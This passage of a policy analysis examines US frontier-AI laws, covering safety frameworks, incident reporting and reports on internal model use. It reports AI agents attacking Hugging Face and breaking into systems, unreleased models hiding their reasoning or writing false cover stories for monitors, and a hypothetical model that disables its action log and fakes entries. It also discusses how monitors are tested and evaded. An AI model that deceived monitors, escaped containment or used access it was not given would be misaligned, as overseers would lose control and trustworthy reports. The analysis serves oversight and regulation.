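The autonomy result is the least well supported. OpenAI relied on proxy tests, which measure something related to autonomy, and on the opinion of experts, including its own Safety Advisory Group. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Readers therefore have little reason to treat the question as closed, although this doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex could work alone for long enough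 to be dangerous.

OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the wording in the safety report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. SB 53's good-faith exception covers a developer's statements but not a failure to follow its own framework. If a judge rejected OpenAI's reading, the company's good faith might therefore reduce the penalty but not remove the violation. If the safety report changed the framework rather than clarifying it, OpenAI would have had to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days.

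### Enforcement since January 2026

The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Nolan reports that penalties could reach millions of dollars depending on severity and duration. But duration is not in the penalty clause, so the state would probably need to prove several separate violations to reach that total.

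The rest of the industry's compliance is hard to assess because SB 53 makes no official responsible for collecting frameworks or listing the companies that owe one. Anyone who wants to check has to visit each company's website. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Compliance will be somewhat easier to check in New York, where the office must publish a list of large developers that have registered with it and can make rules requiring them to submit their frameworks.

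Attorney General Rob Bonta's public action has centered on a different event. OpenAI said in July 2026 that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a popular repository for open-source AI tools, KQED reported. Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). His office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. Around the same time, he said his team was looking "very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026).

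Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). Much of the case, which the state still has to prove, concerns what the company told people about its safety practices. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, when it had missed or ignored signs that they had escaped. It also alleges that the company did not follow its own internal policies.

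The alleged conduct closely resembles what SB 53 prohibits, but the complaint's caption cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. That choice makes sense because California's unfair competition law covers unlawful and misleading business practices generally, and a nuisance claim can lead to a court order to fix the problem, while SB 53 by itself provides only for a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A breach of SB 53 could also serve as the unlawful practice in an unfair competition claim. SB 53 may therefore be most useful as a source of written promises that the state can enforce under older, stronger laws.

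The state also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If so, even an attorney general with subpoena power can struggle to learn more than a company publishes.

By early December, Bonta and a state senator had introduced a bill to slow AI development and better manage its risks, as CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reported.

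### Whether companies will promise less

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, summed up what SB 53 demands of a company: "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". Many critics think this discourages companies from making specific promises. Suppose one company promises not to release any model that solves more than half of a fixed set of professional hacking tasks until outside testers have spent 200 hours trying and failing to break its safeguards. Another promises to apply appropriate safeguards where a model's capabilities warrant them. Only the first company has made a promise that a prosecutor could easily show it had broken, so its lawyers may well advise it to write more like the second.

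The objection is serious, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex supports it. OpenAI's best defense was that its own wording was unclear. A company with a precise rule would have been in a worse position if it had released the same model in the same way.

A threshold that a company writes for itself can still constrain it. In August OpenAI said that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. According to Fortune (2026), the company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls, and said that its tighter security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But this happened within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, while regulators and the press were watching, so it is weak evidence of what a company would do without a recent attack or close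 scrutiny.

Supporters of the law rely heavily on publicity. Brookings describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn voluntary commitments into public accountability that people can evaluate, monitor and enforce. When a framework is public, journalists, customers and legislators can see whether it is vague and compare it with a rival's. The Midas Project could make its accusation only because it had two public documents to compare. Publicity works much less well on facts that stay inside the company. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 helps by protecting employees who work on these risks if they report a violation to the attorney general, but a law shouldn't have to rely on someone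 risking a career. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act would add outside audits of whether a developer follows its framework, which would help with verification but not with weak promises.

The ban on false statements also stops a company from publishing a loose framework and then telling customers that its safety rules are the strictest in the industry. A company that wants credit for being careful therefore has to publish a careful framework. But the ban does not constrain an honest company with low standards, and the FRONTIER Act's narrower version would lose much of the benefit.

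Only the last of these replies, minimum requirements, deals with weak promises directly. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to issue regulations setting minimum requirements for frameworks on every subject in section 4(a), and then review them every year. For instance, the regulations could require each threshold to specify a test and a result, and each result to have a consequence.

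There are good arguments for waiting to write detailed rules. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues (2026), defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing too fast to be sure which rules would work. The companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and lets government verify what they say. A regulator who required a particular test in 2027 might find that every model passed it by 2028. Detailed rules could also burden smaller developers most, since they can't absorb costs as OpenAI can. Still, the same report treats the proper level of detail in frameworks as an open question for California. And OpenAI itself has asked for at least one fixed duty. In August it called for California to amend SB 53 to require monitoring models for serious incidents during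 training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

Requiring companies to be precise is a reasonable compromise. A regulator can require a company to state its tests, its thresholds and what happens if a model crosses them, but let the company choose all three. A company could still set a threshold too high, but outsiders could see it and argue about it.

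The bill needs repair before it could do even this. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, frameworks would have to conform to the minimum requirements. But section 4(a) does not mention the regulations that would set them, and the fines in section 4 are for violations of that section, so a developer could argue that it can ignore the minimums without penalty. A court might well disagree, but adding one sentence to section 4(a) would prevent the dispute. The bill also gives the Under Secretary almost complete freedom over how demanding the minimums are. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary, and an administration that disliked the law could meet the deadline with regulations that merely repeat the list of subjects.

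## Reporting safety incidents

The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act all require frontier developers, large or not, to report critical safety incidents to the government. Only California's duty is in force. New York's and Illinois's begin on 1 January 2027, and Illinois allows an extra year for frameworks and audits but not for incident reports. The procedure is much the same under all four. The developer decides whether an event counts, works out when the reporting period began, sends a short report to the right office and amends it if the facts change. Deciding whether an event counts is the hardest step, and the state laws are weakest on it.

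### What counts as an incident

SB 53, in full the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized changes to them or removal of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
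- a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

Deception does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act and the Illinois General Assembly's act use the same list.

The FRONTIER Act lists nearly the same incidents as the state laws, but it counts theft of weights and loss of control even if nobody gets hurt. Under the state laws, if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in the country, the developer would not have to tell any of the three states until the theft led to an injury, when the report would be of little use as a warning.

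Two summaries of the Illinois act omit this condition, which makes the act sound much broader than it is. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* lists unauthorized access to weights and loss of control as reportable events without mentioning injury. Capitol News Illinois describes a duty to report any incident that could cause harm to the state.

Property damage alone can make an event reportable only under the clause on catastrophic risk, which seems to require more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. If thieves stole a model and directed a $2 billion hacking campaign themselves, the state laws would probably not require a report unless the campaign injured someone. The FRONTIER Act adds cyber weapons to the weapons a model might help with, so it would probably cover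 the campaign as well as the theft.

### Deadlines and recipients

| | California | New York | Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Not enacted; reporting system due within 180 days of enactment |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it | Learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | Same as Illinois |
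| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Recipient within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Same as California | Same as California | A law enforcement agency with jurisdiction |
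| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt | Exempt | Confidential filing, with access limited to staff who need it |
| Maximum penalty for not reporting | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately |
| First summary due | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2028 |

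The state penalties again apply only to large frontier developers.

New York's reporting deadline runs from when a company determines that an incident has occurred "or" when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The better reading is that whichever comes first starts the deadline, because otherwise any company could extend it by scheduling its safety committee late. For example, a company that learned enough on Monday, but whose committee didn't formally determine that an incident had occurred until Friday, could argue that it had until the following Monday to report. The new office could settle the question with a rule.

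The developer files a short report giving the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. (Large developers have a separate duty to send officials routine summaries of risk from internal use.) None of the state laws requires a developer to explain the cause or amend its report, though they allow amendments. New York's office can consider requiring more information after an incident, and the Under Secretary could add to the federal form by regulation.

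In the most dangerous cases, a careful developer would both call the police and file the ordinary 72-hour report. The FRONTIER Act requires that report "except as provided" in the 24-hour rule, so a developer could argue that telling the police is enough. The drafters probably did not intend that, because it would leave the Commerce Department uninformed in the cases where the bill lets the Secretary issue an emergency order.

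A federal law could also reduce the number of reports. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law whose incident reporting requirements are equivalent to or stricter than the state's. A developer can then satisfy California's rule by declaring that it will follow the federal law and doing so. New York has a similar arrangement, but the developer must send the state a copy of each report when it files the report federally. Illinois will accept a federal law only if it also requires equivalent outside audits.

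### Stolen weights on 1 March 2027

Suppose a large developer discovers at 9:00 on Monday, 1 March 2027, that someone has copied the weights of its newest frontier model. The table shows when its reports would be due, depending on what else it knows then. The last row assumes that Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced and that the reporting system is running, which is very unlikely by March.

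| | Theft only | Theft that has already injured someone | Theft that has injured someone and puts others in imminent danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No report | 16 March | 9:00 on 2 March to an appropriate authority, and 16 March to the state office |
| New York | No report | 9:00 on 4 March | 9:00 on 2 March to an appropriate authority, and 9:00 on 4 March to the state office |
| Illinois | No report | 9:00 on 4 March | 9:00 on 2 March to an appropriate authority, and 9:00 on 4 March to the agency and attorney general |
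| FRONTIER Act | 9:00 on 4 March | 9:00 on 4 March | 9:00 on 2 March to law enforcement, and probably 9:00 on 4 March to the Under Secretary |

If the developer does not learn until 14:00 on 8 March that the theft has led to an injury, the state reporting periods start then. The New York and Illinois reports would be due at 14:00 on 11 March, and the California report on 23 March.

The injury condition also undermines the state laws' 24-hour rule, which covers imminent danger from a critical safety incident. Suppose nobody has been hurt, but the thief threatens to use the model in a poison attack the next day. The theft isn't a critical safety incident until it has injured someone, so a rule meant to prevent deaths would, read literally, apply only after the first injury. Any sensible company would call the police anyway, but the rule wouldn't require it to. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem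 because it counts the theft itself as an incident.

### Deception that harms nobody

Suppose instead that a model the company uses to maintain its own software switches off a tool that records the model's actions, then writes fake log entries to cover the gap. An engineer finds the fake entries at 9:00 on 1 March. Nothing has been stolen, nobody has been hurt, and the software works fine.

All four definitions could cover a model that fakes a log, because the deception clause has no injury condition. The reports would be due at 9:00 on 4 March under New York law, Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, and on 16 March under California law. State law is therefore stricter about a faked log than about the theft of the whole model, which seems backwards.

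Whether the company must report depends on whether the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Engineers might disagree about this: one might say that a model that hides from its monitors could also do so while helping to cause a catastrophe, and another that the model was just removing a slow tool, a bad behavior it learned in training. The developer makes the first judgment, and it has an obvious interest in choosing the second interpretation, which would spare it from reporting.

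Small changes to the facts also change the answer:

| Event, with nobody hurt | Three state laws | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| The model fakes its logs in ordinary work, showing materially increased catastrophic risk | Report | Report |
| It fakes them in a test of whether it will fake logs | No report | No report |
| It fakes them in a test of hacking skill, showing the same increase in risk | Probably report, since the test was not designed to elicit deception | Probably report |
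| It deceives a customer, but not its developer | No report | No report |
| It escapes its developer's control without deceiving anyone | No report | Report |
| A hacker tries to reach the weights but fails | No report | No report |

### Break-ins by AI agents in 2026

AI agents, meaning models that can take actions on computers, carried out the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 and the four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed. Both companies disclosed the incidents publicly. If either also filed a report with California, that report would be confidential.

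California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force at the time, and it probably did not require developers to report a break-in as such. It covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer would have had to report if its model had also deceived the developer in a way that demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. But bypassing a barrier is different from deceiving the people monitoring it, and outsiders mostly lack the details needed to tell which happened. Other laws, such as data breach laws, may apply if an intruder reaches personal information, though those duties usually fall on the organization that held the data.

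The FRONTIER Act would do better here because it has no injury condition, but it does not define loss of control. A developer whose model attacked the wrong computer during a hacking test might therefore argue that the model was following instructions and the test had a faulty boundary. A clear definition would help, and it should include any case in which a model acts on systems its developer did not mean it to reach.

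Members of Congress responded quickly to the OpenAI case. On 23 July, House members unveiled a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add language to it on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Containment rules could prevent some break-ins, but officials would still need a way to learn about those that happen.

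The public does not yet know what incident reports California has received. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's list of required agency reports, gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first summary of incidents and shows none filed. That summary will contain only anonymized, aggregated information. Because so few companies train frontier models, the office may have to leave out a great deal to keep readers from guessing which company had which incident. Publishing the number of reports would still be useful, even if it is zero, because a zero for 2026, a year with several public break-ins, would be good evidence that the definition is too narrow.

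### How soon, how much and how publicly

The case for a short deadline is strongest when model weights are stolen. The thieves may also be inside another company's network, and the government can warn that company only if the first one reports the theft. But early reports are often wrong. After three days, a security team may know that a large file was taken but not who took it or whether it was the real model. A 15-day deadline gives the team time to find out.

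Congress faced the same choice when it passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022. It required companies to report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that an incident had occurred, and to send supplements when they learned substantial new information. The same approach would suit AI incidents. A developer could send a few sentences within 72 hours and a full explanation within, say, 30 days. New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act already have the short deadline but don't require a follow-up. California requires a single report, with a 15-day deadline that is too late for a warning. Because the report doesn't have to explain the cause, it may also contain too little detail to learn much from.

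A broad definition produces more false alarms. The FRONTIER Act's clause on weights could cover an employee who opened a folder without permission and closed it a minute later. Officials who receive hundreds of reports like that may miss the one that matters, and every report takes up a safety team's time. But there are few frontier developers. If ten companies each filed one report a week, a small office could read all 520 a year. The injury condition is a much more serious problem, because it may keep the number of reports close to zero until a disaster happens. The 2022 cyber law is a reasonable compromise because it covers a substantial loss of confidential information even if nobody gets hurt, but leaves out attacks that could succeed but haven't.

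Rep. Trahan's revisions of 19 November 2026 go further, covering near misses, deception of the developer, and incidents that the developer should have known about. The bill as introduced already covers some deception, but the other two would be new. Near misses are worth reporting because they show which safeguards are close to failing. But large companies constantly face attempted intrusions, so the definition would need a limit. It could cover only cases in which a single remaining safeguard prevented an incident.

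A "should have known" standard matters because the introduced bill starts the reporting clock only when a developer learns certain facts, and a company that doesn't look for incidents may never learn them. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company missed or ignored signs that its models had escaped. A company that merely missed such signs could argue that it never learned enough to start the clock. The standard's drawback is that after a disaster, almost any odd log entry can look like something the company should have noticed. A rule tied to reasonable monitoring at the time would be fairer than one based on what investigators later discovered.

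Members of Congress have also proposed reporting duties outside the FRONTIER Act, including in an AI Incident Reporting Act. A House bill introduced on 25 June 2026 would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Capability reports could give officials a warning before anything goes wrong, whereas incident reports usually come after a safeguard has failed. Having both would help, because officials would take a report of a model's stolen weights far more seriously if they knew the model could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks.

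There are good reasons to keep the first report confidential. It may describe a security hole that the company hasn't closed. The California legislature also found that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, and companies tend to write more frankly when competitors and journalists won't read the report. But secrecy has drawbacks. CalMatters (2025) points out that even the California legislators and governor who receive incident reports may see them with alleged trade secrets removed. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that it is unclear what consequences the reports will have.

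Confidentiality also does little to reassure a company that fears a fine. The 2022 cyber law largely bars regulators from using a report against the company that filed it. None of the three state AI laws offers similar protection, and Illinois sends every report to the attorney general, the only official who can sue for penalties under its act. A company that is unsure whether its model's deception was serious enough to report therefore has a reason not to report it. A narrow protection for prompt, honest reports would probably bring in more information. The protection should not shield the company from penalties for the underlying violation if investigators find independent evidence of that violation.

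In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission took a more public approach to cyber incidents by requiring listed companies to disclose them within four business days of deciding that they were material. Investors need that information quickly, but it is less useful to defenders if the company has to leave out the technical details. For AI incidents, the best arrangement would be a detailed confidential report first, then a short public account once the company has fixed the problem. No state law requires the public account, and neither does the FRONTIER Act. Section 5 of the Act expressly exempts outside assessors' reports from the Freedom of Information Act, but section 4 has no matching exemption for incident reports, so the Commerce Department might have to rely on the general exemption for confidential business information to keep them confidential.

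### Employees who report

An employee may know about an incident that the company has not reported or does not have to report. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from retaliating against certain employees who go to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Weak security around a model that could help with a biological weapon might be such a danger, even if nobody has stolen the weights. LawAI notes that the company has no duty to report such a danger to the Office of Emergency Services.

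These special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers fake log entries would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations and may not help if the danger breaks no law. Anyone can file an incident report with California's Office of Emergency Services, but SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover reports made there, so an employee would do better to start with the attorney general.

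SB 53 gives the employees it does cover fairly strong protection. For example, if an employee shows that protected activity contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can order temporary relief and award attorney's fees. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the reporting employee every month and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. They need not share a report with an officer or director whom the employee accuses in it.

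Illinois copies the internal channel and also protects reports to its emergency management agency. It also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who reports a violation of the AI law in good faith, so the engineer on another team would have more protection there. New York dropped whistleblower protections from the final RAISE Act, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The FRONTIER Act's reporting section would let the public file confidential incident reports but includes no protection against retaliation.

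Outside evaluators have less protection than employees. LawAI finds that SB 53 does not protect evaluators from retaliation for reporting or for helping a government investigation. An evaluation company that reported a client could lose its contract and its access to future models. This gap in protection is serious because outside evaluators are among the few people who can notice a dangerous model and whose income does not depend entirely on its developer.

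## Reporting on models used inside the company

A developer must publish a report on a model when it releases the model. If only employees use the model, a large frontier developer has to inform only the government, and other developers don't have to inform anyone outside the company. California requires large developers to send officials confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The New York and Illinois laws take the same approach, and the FRONTIER Act would create a federal version.

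### Why release is a poor trigger

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 4 January 2027, starts using it for its own research that week and releases it on 5 July. The public report is due on the day of release, six months after internal use began. During those months the model may have had access to source code and computing clusters that are never available to customers. It may also have been used to build a more capable successor, in which case the report would not cover the company's best model.

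A developer that never releases a model never owes a public report on it. Companies normally release models because they need revenue, but they can also earn money from what a model produces. SB 53 defines deployment as making the model itself available to a third party, so a company that used a secret model to design drugs and sold only the designs would probably not be deploying the model.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. According to more than two dozen sources, many employees no longer believe that the companies can safely release these models, which have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some models hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff are debating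 whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only or to stop training new ones.

The article relies on anonymous sources, gives no test results an outsider could check, and does not report how many employees hold these views. But some of the background is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

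An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Slower releases may be wise, but they also lengthen the period in which only the company's staff know what a model can do. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility starts in training, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Anthropic's answer is a good argument for reporting rules that apply before release.

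### What the laws require, and who reads the reports

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from their own use of frontier models. The FRONTIER Act imposes a similar duty but gives officials more to do with the result.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
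|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the Under Secretary accepts |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Duty to review the summaries | None | The Under Secretary must review each one |
| Who else can see them | No express power to share them | State attorneys general who opt in |
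| Public account of them | None | None |
| What officials can do next | No specific power beyond suing over violations | Order an outside assessment of a very large developer; suspend internal use if catastrophic risk is imminent |
| Maximum penalty for not filing | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately |

California's arrangement is weak. The act's clauses on reviewing incident reports, sharing them and publishing yearly figures do not mention the internal-use summaries, so the office could lawfully leave an alarming one unread. An official who did read it could presumably alert the attorney general, who can sue if a summary is missing or misleading or if the company broke its own safety framework. But the act gives the office no power to demand more detail, inspect the company or restrict the model.

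The bill summary from Rep. Trahan's office says developers must report catastrophic risk from their models, including internal use. The bill's text is narrower. It creates a channel for reports on any frontier model, but requires developers to file only the summaries on internal use.

Both also require the published framework to cover decisions about internal use, though California's rule applies only to extensive use. Read literally, the bill would count testing a model as internal use, which makes little sense because the decision to use the model depends on the test results. Neither rule stops a company from using a dangerous model, but large developers have to follow their own frameworks. If a large developer promises in its framework to keep new models away from its training code until its monitoring works, that promise is enforceable.

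Neither text specifies what a summary must contain. A developer might only need to write, "We assessed internal use and found no material catastrophic risk." The Under Secretary could fix this, because the bill allows regulations on the format of reports, but California's office has no comparable express power. The texts also don't define internal use. A developer could argue that a model which attacks another company during a test is in development, not in use, and leave the attack out of its summary.

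The most important omission comes from the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers only single incidents that cause mass casualties or enormous damage. Faster AI research is not such an incident, so a company whose models had doubled the speed of its research could conclude in good faith that no catastrophic risk was foreseeable and never report the doubling.

### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

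Officials have good reason to want that number. If AI speeds up AI research, dangerous abilities arrive sooner than governments expect, and safety staff have less time to study each model before the next one replaces it.

The best public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

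METR relied heavily on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

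The estimate varies considerably with the method of analysis. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with different treatments of the benchmarks and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Benchmarks also favor tasks with clear right answers. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, a broader claim than METR's finding.

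METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. If the causes simply add together, a pace that rose from 1 to 2 would have risen to only about 1.2 without AI. Even so, Bot Mutiny reports that METR thinks AI cannot yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

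In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself), Mowshowitz (2026) argues that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump in early 2026 and otherwise no change in pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made the single-jump explanation hard to believe. A regulator who learns about models only at release would have only the less informative public data.

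Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, and METR disclosed that most of the evidence it found most informative had been removed. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the central question. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

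A company's public account may be less informative than its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but it gave readers little idea of how close the estimate was to 2.

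That difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in an amended S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. SB 53 does not require developers to announce a crossed threshold between releases.

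### What a useful quarterly report would contain

An official needs to know what the company's models are allowed to do and whether anyone there would notice if a model did something that wasn't allowed. The entries below are for a fictional developer in the first quarter of 2027.

| Item | Invented entry | Why an official would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Models in use | Two unreleased frontier models, the newer one used by 900 staff since 2 January | Shows how far the company is ahead of its public models |
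| Permissions | The newer model can edit training code and start small experiments; a person must approve large ones | Shows what the model could damage before anyone stepped in |
| Research done by AI | AI started 55 percent of experiments, up from 30 percent; benchmark scores rose 1.8 times as fast as in 2025 | Gives early warning of acceleration |
| Monitoring | Automated monitors covered 36 million of 40 million actions and flagged 12,000; staff checked 600 flags at random and confirmed 9 violations | Allows an estimate of the violations nobody confirmed |
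| Incidents | Three that no law required the company to report, including a model's use of a password it had not been given | Shows which safeguards are close to failing |

The monitoring entry shows why totals matter, because nine confirmed violations can sound reassuring without them. Nine out of 600 is 1.5 percent, which would mean 180 violations across all 12,000 flags. That estimate excludes violations among the 4 million actions the monitors never covered, and any they covered but failed to flag.

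The company could estimate that last group by planting known violations. If staff planted 200 and the monitors flagged 170, their catch rate would be 85 percent, and the 180 violations would imply a total of about 212 among the monitored actions. The real number could be higher, since a model trying to hide will be harder to catch than a planted example. Such tests are worth running. Bot Mutiny also reports that, in a three-week exercise, METR and another group, Redwood Research, found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected production, but METR has not verified this.

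The share of research done by AI is the hardest item to measure. Counting lines of code is easy, but AI may write long programs of little value, and faster coding does not speed up research much if researchers are waiting for chips to run their experiments. Surveys have problems too. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it criticized the company's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Based on other evidence, METR still agreed that the risk was very low. A report should therefore give several measures, defined the same way every quarter, so that an official can at least follow the trend.

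The leading companies could report much of this with little effort. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* shows that Anthropic already had internal tests of AI research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the staff survey.

Quarterly reports can still arrive too late. The model in the table went into use on 2 January and would first appear in a report at the end of March. If progress is twice as fast as before, those three months bring as much progress as six months used to. The company could avoid most of this delay by sending a short notice within a few days of giving a much more capable model wide internal access.

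### Secrets, security and rivals

Anthropic told METR that its redactions aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious objection, for safety as well as commercial reasons. If a company disclosed its estimate of how much a new training method helped, rivals would know which method to copy. Rivals who saw its forecast of next year's models might cut corners on safety to keep up.

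Confidential filing would address most of this concern, because rivals would not see the reports. But a spy who broke into the one government office holding them could learn which models every large developer was running and which of the models' actions nobody monitored. Officials who leave for jobs in industry could also take what they learned with them. The best protection is to leave out what officials don't need. They need to know how fast models are improving and how many planted violations the monitors caught, but not the training methods behind the improvement or how the monitors work. The bill should also expressly exempt the reports from the Freedom of Information Act.

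Another approach is to keep the sensitive records at the company and have an outsider read them there, as METR did. An outside reader can compare the private account with the public one, which an official who receives only a summary cannot do. But METR was there by invitation, and it acknowledged that criticizing the redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had also received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. An outside reader with a legal right of access would be in a stronger position. The FRONTIER Act would give that right to the outside verifiers of very large developers. The verifiers would see unredacted material and would have to cover internal use.

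Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. This would need no new law and could get the full METR report to legislators quickly. But a subpoena is a poor substitute for regular reporting, because Congress has to know what to ask for, and the answer covers only one company at one point in time.

The public learns little from any of these arrangements. But Anthropic let METR publish its estimate of a roughly twofold acceleration, which suggests that companies can disclose some headline numbers without revealing their methods. Large developers could publish a few such numbers each quarter and keep the rest confidential. California could make a smaller improvement immediately. Its law requires the state's emergency office to review incident reports and allows it to share them, and those clauses could be extended to cover the internal-use summaries.

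## Giving the government access before release

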